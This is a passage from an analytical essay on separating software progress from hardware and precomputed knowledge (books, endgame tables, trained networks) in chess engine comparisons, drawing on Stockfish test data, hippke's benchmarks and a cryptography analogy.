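The apparent levelling off after 1997 may come largely from using Rybka 3 to judge the moves. Regan warns that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stops distinguishing between players at some rating below 3100. A stronger engine loses credit whenever it finds a better move than Rybka's. The ratings also depend on the hardware each program used.

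Leaving out a fixed number of opening moves removes only part of the book's influence. Deep Blue played 17 book moves in the second game of the 1997 match. Starting at turn 9 leaves nine of them in the sample, and skipping the first 12 turns, as Guid and Bratko did, would leave five. Later moves also benefit from the time the book saved.

Regan's rule against lopsided positions does not exclude endgame tables either, because many of the endings they cover are level. Haworth proposed judging play against the tables, since their results are exact, and testing people and computers without tables this way. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) similarly used three- and four-piece endings to study Leela's errors with and without search. To keep tables out of a comparison, however, a tester would have to discard every position from which the engine's search could reach them, and game records usually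 do not show which positions those are.

A trained evaluation affects every move, so its influence can't be removed by choosing different positions. Replacing Rybka 3 with a modern Stockfish as the reference engine would extend the scale to stronger engines, but it would also favour engines trained on Stockfish's scores, because they would tend to agree with it.

Accuracy is also not quite the same as winning, because it ignores how hard a move is for the opponent to answer. AIcrowd's *Challenge Summary & Winner Announcement* describes a recent contest whose organisers first used an engine to measure how much each entry's moves lost on average. The best entry lost 19.4 hundredths of a pawn per move, compared with 68.6 for a baseline using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The organisers still decided the winners by having the entries play each other.

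The methods affect each kind of precomputed knowledge as follows:

| Method | Opening book | Endgame tables | Tuned constants | Trained network | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching components off | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept, unless the engine has a switch | The old engine may lose a book its makers could afford |
| Engine from before networks | Unaffected | Unaffected | Kept | Removed | The match misses later search improvements |
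| Same starting positions | Removed if play starts beyond the book | Kept | Kept | Kept | The choice of positions changes the Elo gap |
| Chess960 | Ordinary books removed | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept | Old engines do not know the castling rules |
| Ending games by table verdict | Kept | Shared for finishing games, but search lookups remain | Kept | Kept | Engines get credit for endings they might misplay |
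| Size and memory limits | Large books removed | Large tables removed | Kept | Large networks removed, small ones kept | Entrants gain by compressing code |
| Scoring moves | Partly removed | Partly removed | Kept | Kept | Engines gain by agreeing with the judge |

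## How can precomputed knowledge be priced when it cannot be removed?

A tester who can't remove a resource from an engine can leave it in and account for it in compute. This includes the extra compute the engine would need during games to play as well without the resource, and the compute used to make the resource beforehand. Testers usually report strength in Elo, so the first step is to convert Elo into compute.

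### Why not use Elo?

The Stockfish developers played version 17 against version 14 with different handicaps in thinking time. They ran every match from two sets of openings, one that favours White heavily and one of ordinary three-move openings. Each match had 71,680 games. Each engine started with the time listed below and gained 1 percent of that time for every move it made.

| Version 17's time | Version 14's time | Version 17's lead, lopsided openings (Elo) | Version 17's lead, three-move openings (Elo) |
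|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 165 | 108 |
| 10 s | 40 s | 42 | 11 |
| 10 s | 60 s | 7 | −5 |
| 10 s | 80 s | −18 | −15 |
| 60 s | 60 s | 164 | 72 |
| 60 s | 240 s | 88 | 19 |
| 60 s | 360 s | 63 | 12 |
| 60 s | 480 s | 46 | 7 |

With ten seconds each, the newer version leads by 165 Elo or by 108, depending only on the starting positions. The time odds, meaning how many times as much time version 14 needs to draw level, vary much less. Interpolating between the rows gives about 6.5 for the lopsided openings and 5.3 for the others, both close to the sixfold speedup that Stockfish advertised for version 17.

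Draws cause most of the disagreement in Elo, because ordinary openings produce more of them. The developers also use a scale that corrects for this. They play each opening twice with colours reversed, count the pairs each engine wins (a 2–0 pair counts double), and take 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. On that scale the leads are 185 and 155 at ten seconds, and 221 and 205 at sixty seconds, compared with 164 and 72 in ordinary Elo at sixty seconds. The corrected scale is much steadier, but it still doesn't measure how much computing the improvement is worth.

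For the longer games, the project gives time odds of 16. That figure must be an extrapolation, because the published results stop at a factor of 8, with version 17 still ahead from both sets of openings. The matches show only that the factor is above 8. Extending the last few results in a straight line gives a factor from 12 to 18, depending on the openings and the scale.

Time odds therefore depend on thinking time, so a tester has to state the thinking time used. The Elo lead from the lopsided openings is the same at ten seconds and at sixty, but version 14 needs a larger multiple of time to catch up in the longer games because extra time adds less strength there. On a 1995 computer, which examines far fewer positions per move, the multiple could well be below five.

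In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano was flexible about how to count computation, but wrote that "the important thing is that the cost is linear in the measurement". Time odds are linear in this sense, because an engine that needs six times the time needs six times the computation. Elo is not, because gaining a hundred points may take half a doubling of speed or several doublings.

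### What is an endgame table worth in speed?

Six-piece tables added 15.8 Elo to Stockfish 11 in ten-second games. To convert this, a tester needs to know what a faster processor adds at the same time control, and the project has measured that too:

| Speedup | Gain in 10-second games (Elo) | Gain in 60-second games (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5 | no figure |
| 4% | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 8% | 13.7 | 12.2 |
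| 16% | 32.4 | 20.9 |

The table's 15.8 Elo lies between the gains for 8 and 16 percent. Interpolating gives

8 + 8 × (15.8 − 13.67) / (32.42 − 13.67) ≈ 8.9

so Stockfish 11 without tables would have played about as well on a processor 9 percent faster. The gains in the ten-second column have margins of about 3 Elo, so anything from 6 to 11 percent fits the data. A separate tournament supports the estimate. There a 20 percent difference in thinking time was worth about 40 Elo to version 11, which puts the tables at 7 to 9 percent.

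The rate has to come from the same version of the engine. In that tournament, the 20 percent was worth only about 25 Elo to Stockfish 15. Its gain of 2.7 Elo from tables therefore equals about 2 percent in speed, whereas the older rate would give 1.3 percent.

Converting Elo gains to equivalent speedups also helps show whether tables matter less in longer games. In a development version of Stockfish 10, the gain from tables fell from 20 Elo to 10.55 when the testers allowed six times as much time. The equivalent speedup fell from about 11 percent to 7. Part of the apparent decline occurred because any improvement is worth fewer Elo in longer games, and the margins of error could account for the rest.

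The exchange rate between Elo and speed depends heavily on how fast the engine is already running. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, another post from July 2021, hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine. The first four halvings, from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, lowered its rating by 97 Elo. The last four, from 68,000 to 4,300, lowered it by 899. A fixed gain of 16 Elo would therefore match the effect of nearly 60 percent more speed at the top of that range, but only 5 percent more at the bottom. The early steps had only about 100 games each, so their individual results are unreliable, but the overall pattern is clear. Houdini 3, another engine, showed the same pattern, although its gains from extra speed held up for longer.

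The same method can roughly convert the neural network's gain into an equivalent increase in speed. When the developers merged the network in August 2020, it gained 93 Elo in ten-second games, about as much as running the engine 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, if the rate measured for version 11 holds that far. This estimate covers only the computing time the network saved during play.

### What could a 1995 team have afforded?

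hippke's post gives the speeds needed to compare preparation time on old and new hardware. Stockfish ran at 71,485,000 positions a second on a 2021 desktop processor, the AMD 5950X, and at 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. The desktop was about 11,500 times faster, so a day of work on it equals about 31.5 years on the Pentium, and a year on the Pentium equals 46 minutes on the desktop.

Christiano's rule doesn't specify how large a budget to assume. Suppose a well-equipped team could run twenty of these Pentiums for a year. The desktop has 16 cores, so each core does the work of about 720 Pentiums, and the team's budget is roughly 240 modern core-hours.

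| Resource | Modern core-hours | Time on one Pentium 75 | Time on twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scoring of positions for the small Sable network | 2 | 2 months | 3 days |
| Six-piece endgame tables | 720 | 59 years | 3 years |
| Seven-piece endgame tables | 700,000 | 57,000 years | 2,900 years |
| Cerebellum opening book (2016) | 1.2 million | 99,000 years | 4,900 years |

Cerebellum and the seven-piece tables exceed the budget under any assumptions. The six-piece tables exceed it by only a factor of three, which is too close to settle because the machine speeds are imprecise. For old machines, hippke puts the error at "a factor of a few".

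The Pentium's speed probably comes from hammerklavier's results in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a 2017 forum thread. After two years of failed attempts, hammerklavier managed to compile only Stockfish 6 for processors that old, while hippke's list is for Stockfish 8. The readings ranged from 6,200 to almost 7,500 positions a second, and the higher one would shorten the 31.5 years to 26. Another benchmark list gives only 5,626 positions a second for Stockfish 9 on a 150 MHz Pentium, which is slower than the 75 MHz machine.

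The choice of hardware is also a judgement. hippke limited the comparison to processors that cost less than $1,000 at the time, which suits a programmer selling software for home computers but not IBM. The calculation also assumes that preparation has sped up as much as chess search has. Neural network training has probably sped up more, because graphics cards and vector instructions suit it well.

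Memory is a stronger reason than speed to conclude that hammerklavier's Pentium could not have generated the six-piece tables. The generator needed 32 GB, and the Pentium had 64 MB. Ronald de Man's 2026 generator, however, needs 128 GB for the largest eight-piece tables. Removing a piece divides the number of positions by about 64, so a six-piece table should need around 32 MB. A 1995 team that knew his method might have fitted the work into memory, though perhaps it would have taken longer.

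The team would then have needed to store 149 GiB of results. In a 2020 discussion also called *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Zenmastur recalled building a disk array for an employer in 1993 or 1994 that held just under 24 GB. At home Zenmastur had two 650 MB drives, enough for the five-piece set of 939 MiB. Vincent Lejeune's ordinary PC of the period had a 120 MB disk. An enthusiast could therefore have stored the five-piece tables, but the six-piece tables would not have fit even on the employer's array.

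Limiting a modern engine to the old machine's memory weakens its search only slightly. In sixty-second games, Stockfish 15.1 lost no measurable strength when its developers cut its table of examined positions from 64 MB to 16 MB, the size hammerklavier used. It lost about 21 Elo at 4 MB and about 48 at 1 MB. A Pentium 75 examines 1.1 million positions in three minutes, roughly as many as Stockfish examines per move in those games, so the losses should be similar on that machine.

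### Spreading the cost over every game

Another way to account for preparation is to divide the time it takes among the games that benefit. Preparation saves time overall once the number of games exceeds the preparation time divided by the time saved per game.

For Stockfish 11 with an hour per game on one core, a 9 percent saving is about 0.09 core-hours. The six-piece tables took 720 core-hours to compute, so they reduce total computing only after about 8,000 games. Stockfish 15 saves only 2 percent, so it needs 36,000 games. In the developers' ten-second games, which use about 16 seconds a side with the increments, even version 11 needs 1.8 million. The hour-long estimates overstate the tables' benefit because they use savings measured in fast games.

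A popular engine easily passes these thresholds. Even Leela's self-play, which took about 2.6 million chip-hours, amounts to nine chip-seconds per game when spread over a billion games. Dividing by the number of games is the right way to decide whether the computing was worthwhile.

Cost per game is a poor measure of what programmers have learned, though. It falls for the same table whenever more people download the engine, even if no algorithm changes. A company in 1995 would also have had to finish the whole computation before selling its first copy, so a low cost per game in 2020 would not have helped it.

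### The same fault in cryptography

Cryptographers have had a similar problem with uncounted precomputation. They often describe a system as having a security level of 2^128, meaning that no attack with a good chance of success takes much less than 2^128 steps. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, pointed out that the standard definitions count the steps needed to run an attack but not those needed to find it. Under these definitions, an attack can therefore count as fast even if it contains the results of a computation that nobody could ever carry out.

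One of their examples works much like an endgame table. P-256 is a widely used elliptic curve, a set of about 2^256 points with a rule for adding them. Everyone knows a base point *P* and a user's public point *Q*, and the attacker wants the secret number *k* for which *Q* = *kP*.

1. In advance, the attacker starts from a known multiple of *P* and keeps adding further known multiples. The current point determines which one comes next, so two walks that ever meet will follow the same path from then on.
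2. A walk stops at a point whose coordinate ends in 86 binary zeros. The attacker stores that point and its multiple of *P*, and repeats the process until there are about 2^86 stored points.
3. To attack a user, the attacker begins a walk at a point made from *Q* and follows the same rule. If it runs into any of the earlier walks, it ends at a stored point, and simple arithmetic then gives *k*.

Each attempt succeeds at least 23 percent of the time and takes about 2^86 steps, so by the standard definition P-256 falls far short of 2^128. But building the store takes about 2^170 steps, trillions of times more than the ordinary attack it is meant to beat. The fault is therefore in the definition, and Bernstein and Lange stress that users of P-256 have nothing to worry about.

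Cryptographers had already tried to prevent this by limiting size. A 1994 definition by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway counted only running time, so it would allow a program containing a giant table of every possible key. Their later version also counted the program's length. Bernstein and Lange's attack gets around this because its table has no more entries than the attack has steps. Size limits on chess engines have the same gap, because a small trained network can fit within them.

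Bernstein and Lange also reject the argument that preparation stops mattering once an attacker spreads it over many targets. If the attacker uses the store against 2^40 users, each user's share of the preparation is still 2^130 steps, more than the 2^128 it would take to attack that user from scratch. The same calculation applies to chess, but people play so many games that the share per game can become negligible. The main objection to ignoring preparation is then that the total may be more computation than anyone can carry out.

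Ignoring preparation is also unsafe, because it overstates the threat more for some systems than for others. A user comparing two systems may therefore pick the weaker one. In chess, a comparison that counts only playing compute likewise favours whichever engine had the most preparation.

Both changes that Bernstein and Lange recommend have a counterpart in chess. One is to measure a computation by chip area multiplied by running time. Stored data then adds to the total for as long as it occupies the chip, and the precomputed attack on P-256 loses its whole advantage. This measure would heavily penalize Stockfish for using 149 GiB of tables that save a few percent of thinking time. It would barely penalize the 2020 network, whose 21 MB is small compared with the memory an engine normally uses for examined positions.

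The other change, which they call constructivity, is closer to Christiano's affordability test. It admits an attack *A* only if some program *B* can print it, and it limits both *B*'s computing and its size. Without the size limit, *B* could contain a finished copy of *A*. In chess, *B* would be the table generator and the training code, and *A* would be the finished engine with its files. Downloading Leela's games would break the rule, because *B* would contain the results of someone else's computing.

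Preparation often happens in several stages. Bernstein and Lange allow for this by letting programs print larger programs, provided the first program is small and every stage has a limit on the computing resources it uses. Stockfish's December 2022 network needs to be assessed in stages like this because it built on an earlier network and on Leela's games.

In *Another look at non-uniformity*, the cryptographers Koblitz and Menezes (2013) propose a different remedy, which is to stop using the "non-uniform" model in practical security proofs. That model allows a separate attack tailored to each size of problem. Requiring one attack to work against a whole family of systems makes tailored preparation harder, but Bernstein and Lange object that it also leaves unmeasured the security of the particular systems people use. Chess960 involves a similar compromise, because its results don't measure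 standard chess.

### Exchanging training for thinking

A tester who knows that an engine had too much preparation might estimate how much more playing compute it would need to play equally well with less. The estimate could use Jones's finding for Hex that ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the playing compute. At that ratio, the playing compute needed for constant strength is proportional to the training compute raised to the power −1.18, because 10^1.18 is about 15. If a network had a hundred times the permitted training compute, a version trained within the limit would need about 15 × 15 = 225 times as much playing compute to match it.

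We can't safely extrapolate the formula much further than that, even in Hex. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move, so the experiment could show at most a 512-fold saving in playing compute. At the measured rate, that corresponds to about 200 times more training. Modern chess networks exceed a 1995 training budget by a much larger factor.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from training follow a similar pattern in other games. In Jones's experiment, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo until play approached perfection, on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9. A program with twice its opponent's training won about two thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. These results show how strength grows with training, but not how much thinking time the training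 replaces.

Chess could easily have a different rate. Jones's best programs played 9×9 Hex perfectly after less than three hours of training on one graphics card, while no chess engine is close to perfect play. Stockfish also searches differently from AlphaZero and examines millions of positions per move rather than a few hundred. Finding the rate for chess would require training networks on a range of training budgets and measuring how much thinking time makes them equally strong.

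### Retraining a modern design on an old budget

The most direct method would be to rebuild the modern resource with only the computing that the older team could have bought. A tester would take the NNUE design, generate training positions within a 1995 budget, train a network small enough for a 1995 machine, and play it against the handwritten evaluation. Any gain would come from the idea, and the remaining gap to the full modern network would be the part that needed newer computers.

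Nobody seems to have published this experiment for chess. It is probably worth doing, because a 1995 budget would cover more than one might expect. Twenty Pentiums, each searching 6,200 positions a second, would search 3.9 trillion in a year. If scoring each training position takes a search of 10,000 positions, they could score 390 million in that time. Dietrich Kappe thought that 600 million were enough for networks of the early Stockfish type. The twenty machines could score that many in about a year and a half.

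That is quicker than a rounded thousandfold slowdown would give, so the scoring seems possible for a well-funded laboratory, at least with the shallowest searches. Searches ten times as large would need fifteen years. The team would also have had to use a 1995 engine for the scoring, and its evaluations would have been worse than Stockfish's.

The full-sized network would still need too much memory, because training its 21 MB first layer takes at least twice as much memory as using it. Lejeune remembered that computers with a 486, the processor generation before the Pentium, normally had 4 to 8 MB. In the same 2020 discussion, Nickolas Reynolds suggested shrinking the network to fit the machine. Reynolds thought this would probably be the best approach in any era, and that something very like Stockfish's network could run on 1960s computers, but reported no attempt.

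Several projects have met part of the challenge. The Sable network is small enough, but its maker trained it on a modern Apple computer. A contributor to *The future of computer chess* pointed to Minifish, an engine with a neural network that compresses to less than 64 KB. Neither project had to train its network within the computing limits of old hardware.

Other people have tried to use modern ideas on old hardware. Srdja Matovic wrote a chess program in C for an 8-bit Atari home computer and found it hopelessly slow, but still expected that a skilled programmer could fit a compact modern evaluation into 64 KB and beat all the classic programs. Another forum member was less sure, after watching the tiny modern engine 4ku lose a piece to a simple tactic against Constellation, a program from the 1980s. These efforts test whether an old machine can run modern software, so even complete success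 would not show how good a network that machine could have trained.

Jones's work suggests how much computing a proper study might need. Training about 200 Hex networks took roughly 500 hours on graphics cards, and the matches between them took another 100. Chess would need more, but a 1995 computing budget is so small by modern standards that training should be the smaller part of the work. Twenty Pentium-years of position scoring would take about 15 hours on the 2021 desktop.

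## How much measured chess progress remains once precomputed knowledge is taken out?

Most of the progress since the 1990s remains. In April 2020, Stockfish beat a leading engine from 2005 that had a thousand times as much thinking time, and Stockfish didn't get its neural network until a few months later. Over shorter periods, the network accounts for a much larger share of the gains. Stockfish gained about 630 Elo between versions 7 and 15, and 37 percent of that came before the network.

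### Estimates from rating lists

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year for four decades, and that better hardware explained roughly half of this. Grace subtracted the gain expected from faster computers from the total rise in ratings and credited the rest to software. Precomputed knowledge therefore counts as software, whether or not an earlier team had the resources to produce it. Grace does not mention opening books or endgame tables in the analysis of chess.

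Some of the measured progress owes little to precomputed knowledge. To check that software had improved, Grace compared engines on CCRL's list at equal hardware. Relative to Rybka 1.1, from 2006, CCRL rated Rybka 4.1 just over 200 points higher and a version of Komodo 256 points higher. CCRL's testers switch off the engines' own opening books, and the five-piece endgame tables they allow added only about 9 Elo to Stockfish 10. None of the engines Grace compared had an NNUE network, so nearly all of the gain came from search and handcrafted evaluation. But the evidence for a steady gain of 50 Elo a year comes largely from the Swedish list, which lets engines use their own books, and nobody has measured how much of that gain the books caused.

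The estimate of hardware's contribution is too rough for a correction of that size to show. Grace quotes a calculation by David Levy and Monty Newborn in which each extra level of search added 200 Elo between 1978 and 1989, and points out that this would mean software made no progress in those years. Grace estimated a gain of only 0 to 30 Elo from doubling processor speed, based on the Swedish association's change of computers in 2008, while forum members usually assumed 60.

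*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) divides the progress very differently, attributing only 12 percent to algorithmic improvement that is independent of computing power. Much of the disagreement may come from the word "independent". Programmers developed better searches while computers were getting faster, and a search that helps only on a fast machine is not independent of computing power. The two effects are hard to separate in rating histories, but a tester can separate them by running an old engine on a new computer or a new engine on an old one.

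### Stockfish on a 1994 computer

In August 2020, hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang*, an estimate of how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slowed-down copies of itself and several older engines, with a limit on how many positions each could examine. hippke then used old benchmark results, rather than tests on old machines, to identify which processors could have examined that many.

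Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850 Elo, Kasparov's level, when it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, released in 1994, ran 70 million instructions per second. Three years later, Deep Blue still needed 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov.

Stockfish 8 has a handcrafted evaluation, so no trained network contributed to this result. hippke does not mention opening books or endgame tables in the post. The simulated machines all had the same amount of memory, which hippke conceded might be unrealistic for very old ones. hippke estimated that the speeds were off by less than 50 percent. The rating of 2850 is harder to trust, because Kasparov earned it against people, while Stockfish's rating comes from games between engines.

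The post also covers Leela Chess Zero, which reached about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the computing. hippke noted that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it, but left that computing out of the comparison. Including it would increase Stockfish's advantage.

Christiano later used hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 champion he had suggested as the old engine. He chose version 8 rather than a version with a neural network so that compute spent during development would not affect the result. He concluded that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. By the same measure, he thought hardware progress was worth far more than a factor of 1,000.

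That factor of 50 is the closest available answer to Christiano's original question about old hardware, although he read it off a graph and did not play a match. He added that the comparison reverses at the level engines had reached by 2015. Old software basically cannot play that well on any computer, so software progress looks far more important there.

### Old engines on new computers

In July 2021, hippke tested the other half of the proposal. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a match between Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing (range 30 to 35) to equal version 13. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good desktop processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second.

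Eight times more computing raised Stockfish 3's rating by only 189 Elo. The two versions are 379 Elo apart on CCRL's list, so better hardware accounts for half the gap. They are 631 Elo apart in Stockfish's own tests, where the same 189 Elo accounts for only 30 percent. hippke therefore credited algorithms with 50 to 70 percent of the progress. This range comes from dividing one measurement by two different totals, so it is not a margin of error.

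The match was also fairly small, with about 100 rounds per setting and no game longer than 30 seconds. The sample command in hippke's post starts version 14 instead of 13. In a further check of only ten games, hippke found the two engines equal when version 3 examined 10 million positions per move and version 13 examined 375,000, a factor of 27. The ratio of thinking times would probably be smaller, because version 13's network makes each position slower to evaluate.

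Books and tables were off but version 13's network was on, so the factor of 32 includes whatever the network's training data contributed.

The longer comparison used Rebel 6, the 1990s engine. A first overnight run gave no estimate of the Elo gap because Stockfish won all 1,000 games. hippke later rented an Amazon server and ran 18 games at a time against Stockfish 13, one per processor core, again without books, tables or pondering. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and won none, which puts it 941 ± 63 Elo behind on equal hardware.

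To find hardware's share, hippke combined this result with published ratings. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in the Swedish list of December 1996, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on a modern PC. Subtracting Stockfish's 941-point lead from 3630 puts Rebel at 2689 on modern hardware, 274 points above its 1996 rating. The two published ratings are 1215 points apart, so hippke attributed 23 percent of the gap to hardware and 77 percent to algorithms.

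This calculation treats ratings from different lists as if they were on one scale. It may also greatly understate what hardware can do, because Rebel probably didn't get 200 times the computing it had in 1996. hippke assumed it did, and attributed the gain of only 274 Elo to diminishing returns. The settings allowed about 2.1 seconds per move, whereas games for the Swedish list allowed about three minutes. If the server's core was 200 times as fast as the Pentium but had only an 86th of the time, Rebel did little more than twice as much computing per move as in 1996.

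hippke's ratings can still give a rough idea of how much the network affects the result, because they include Stockfish 8:

| Engine | Mid-1990s PC | Modern PC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 (no network) | about 2850 | about 3400 |
| Stockfish 13 (network) | not measured | 3630 |

With Stockfish 8 as the modern engine, the gap from Rebel on the old PC shrinks to 985 points. If we upgrade the computer first and then the engine, algorithms account for 711 of these points, or 72 percent. So removing the network, along with four years of other improvements, lowers the algorithmic share only from 77 to 72 percent.

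Upgrading the engine first changes the estimate much more. Stockfish 8 gained only about 435 points over Rebel on the old PC, or 44 percent of the total. Some of that difference comes from Rebel's short thinking time on the server, and the 486 used for the Stockfish estimate was a little slower than Rebel's Pentium. But even with perfect data, a single percentage for algorithms would be misleading because it depends on which upgrade comes first.

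### Splitting Stockfish's gains at the network

A tournament between Stockfish releases shows more precisely when the gains came. The developers played versions 7 to 15 against each other from three sets of starting positions, at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. Version 12 was the first to use the network.

| Starting positions | Gain, version 7 to 11 (Elo) | Gain, 11 to 12 (Elo) | Gain, 12 to 15 (Elo) | Total (Elo) | Share before the network |
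|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided openings | 231.2 | 174.4 | 222.0 | 627.6 | 37% |
| Three-move openings | 241.8 | 216.6 | 202.5 | 660.9 | 37% |
| Eight-move openings | 206.5 | 174.2 | 173.8 | 554.5 | 37% |

The ratings have error margins of about 4 or 5 Elo. The choice of openings changes the total gain by more than 100 Elo, but the share gained before the neural network was introduced is 37 percent with every set of openings tested.

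Progress also sped up. The first 231 Elo took four years, from January 2016 to January 2020, which is about 58 Elo a year. The remaining 396 Elo took a little over two years, at about 175 a year.

Endgame tables can't have affected this comparison much. The developers don't say whether they used any, but six-piece tables add about 16 Elo to version 7 and 3 to version 15. Using them would have narrowed the gap by about 13 Elo, or 2 percent. Both engines in each game started from the same position, so neither had its own opening book.

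The 37 percent still depends on preparation compute, because it includes changes and constants that the developers chose with Fishtest. In *The future of computer chess*, one forum member wrote that it would be easy to beat all the old engines on their own hardware by taking the best one and optimising all its parameters. Programmers of the time could not practically do this. The forum member counted the result as software progress, but much of it might not qualify under Christiano's test, because the tuning needs modern computers.

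Only part of the other 63 percent comes from precomputed knowledge. The network initially added about 93 Elo, roughly half of the 174 Elo between versions 11 and 12. The rest includes gains from seven months of work on the handcrafted engine and 20 Elo from combining the two evaluations. The 93 Elo also depends partly on incremental updating, which requires no training.

The search kept improving after version 12 too. From the starting position, the last version with a handcrafted evaluation examined 40.6 million positions to reach a depth of 30 half-moves, and version 12 examined 41.4 million, so the network itself barely changed the size of the search. Version 15 needed only 17.5 million and version 17 only 6.3 million. These counts can't be used to calculate precisely how much of the Elo came from the search, because depth does not mean exactly the same thing in every version and a better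 evaluation makes it safer to skip branches, but they do show that programmers were still changing how the engine searches.

Later releases also combine new designs with new data. The Stockfish 19 announcement lists a larger training set, new network inputs that describe pairs of pawns, and a training method that accounts for the later rounding of the network's weights. It gives an Elo figure only for the release as a whole.

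The share that remains depends on what a tester removes. Subtracting only the network's initial 93 Elo leaves 85 percent of the gain measured from lopsided openings. Subtracting 250 Elo, the network's advantage by August 2023, leaves 60 percent. Excluding everything after version 11 leaves 37 percent. Also excluding Fishtest's tuning would leave less, but nobody has measured how much.

### Correcting the factor of 32

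The tournament can also help correct hippke's result for Stockfish 3 and 13, because the developers entered each version a second time with 20 percent more thinking time. The extra time raised version 11's rating by 40.5 Elo in games from the lopsided openings. The gain from version 11 to version 12 was 174.4 Elo, about 4.3 times as large, so version 11 would have needed roughly 1.2^4.3, or 2.2, times as much time to match version 12.

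The same calculation for each release gives an efficiency gain of a factor of 3.0 from version 7 to version 11 and 3.8 from version 12 to version 15. Multiplying these by the factor for version 11 to version 12 makes version 15 about 25 times as efficient as version 7.

The factor from version 11 to version 13 is about 3.1. Dividing hippke's 32 by 3.1 leaves a factor of about 10 for the improvements before the network. A simpler calculation based on Elo gives a factor of about 8. Versions 11 to 13 account for 245 of the 631 Elo gained between versions 3 and 13, or 39 percent. If the same share of the five doublings that make up 32 came in those releases, they account for about two doublings, which leaves about three for the earlier versions.

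Both results are probably too high, because extra time adds less and less strength as a handicap grows. In the match between versions 17 and 14, giving version 14 four times as long narrowed the gap by 124 Elo, while the 20 percent rule predicts 211. If extra time adds strength at that lower rate, the factor for versions 11 to 13 rises from 3.1 to about 7, which leaves about 5 for the earlier improvements.

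Excluding the network-era releases, software made Stockfish roughly 5 to 10 times as efficient over those eight years, compared with 32 times when they are included. Hardware improved by a factor of 8. hippke's conclusion that algorithms contributed more than hardware therefore depends on the network and the work that came with it. Without them, software and hardware contributed about equally in fast games.

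### A thousand times the thinking time

Roman Zhukov ran the most striking test without a neural network in April 2020 and posted it in the forum thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Drost, 2020). A development version of Stockfish from that month played Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, on one core of the same processor. Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move, while Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move.

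Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo with a margin of error of about 55. It examined 187,000 positions per move, while Fruit examined 275 million, so Fruit would have needed more than a thousand times Stockfish's computing to match it. The games started from four-move openings, and Zhukov listed no endgame tables.

This factor is far larger than Christiano's 50, even though the older engine in his comparison was ten years older than Fruit. The main reason is probably the level of play. Christiano asked how little computing new software needed to match an engine on a 1995 computer. Zhukov gave an old engine much more computing than its author would have planned for, and most of the extra time added little strength. In Christiano's terms, the larger factor includes adaptation to bigger computers as well as plain improvement.

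Adaptation is separate from precomputed knowledge. A search can make better use of 275 million positions without containing any stored results, so adaptation can remain after tables, books and networks are removed. Zhukov's Stockfish had no network, and its advantage still depends heavily on how much time the old engine gets.

Developers have good reason to adapt engines to fast hardware. As hippke explained, the best-known competitions let engines search many millions of positions per move, and even the fast games used to test changes allow a few million. hippke suspected that nobody tunes engines for less. Stockfish's 187,000 positions per move are well below that range, so a version tuned for slow machines might have done even better against Fruit.

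Memory did not decide the match either, since Stockfish had 8 MB for its table of examined positions and Fruit had 256 MB. But when forum members debated the result in *The future of computer chess* in October 2025, the veteran chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued that most of the progress was "hardware enabled", because faster computers with more memory allowed methods that earlier programmers physically could not use. He suggested that a fairer test would give Stockfish only 64 KB for its tables.

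Ronald de Man, who posts there as syzygy, replied that he already had 2 GB of memory in 2005, and that processor cores in 2020 were probably less than ten times as fast as they had been then. He wrote that Stockfish without its network would run perfectly well on a computer from 2005 and would crush the engines of the time. He agreed that hardware had made the progress possible, through the internet and through the many fast games that let developers test their changes.

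De Man and Whittington were largely answering different questions. De Man is right that the finished Stockfish does not need a modern computer to beat Fruit. Whittington's argument is stronger when applied to how programmers created Stockfish, because a team in 2005 could not have run all of Fishtest's games.

More recent tests include neural networks. In 2026, Agron Kovaci played Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6.03, a leading engine from 2017, and gave Houdini a hundred times as much time. Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* reports that Stockfish still won 41 games, drew 49 and lost 10, a lead of about 111 Elo. Stockfish had 9 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and 16 MB of memory against Houdini's 256 MB.

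Kovaci's next tournament suggests that thinking time still mattered, contrary to Kovaci's conclusion. Houdini played 20 newer engines, nearly all weaker than Stockfish, with the same hundredfold advantage in thinking time. After 320 of the planned 1,000 games, it had scored 49.7 percent. The extra time had made up for almost nine years of progress by the average opponent, including the neural networks. This tournament also used five-piece endgame tables, which should have made little difference.

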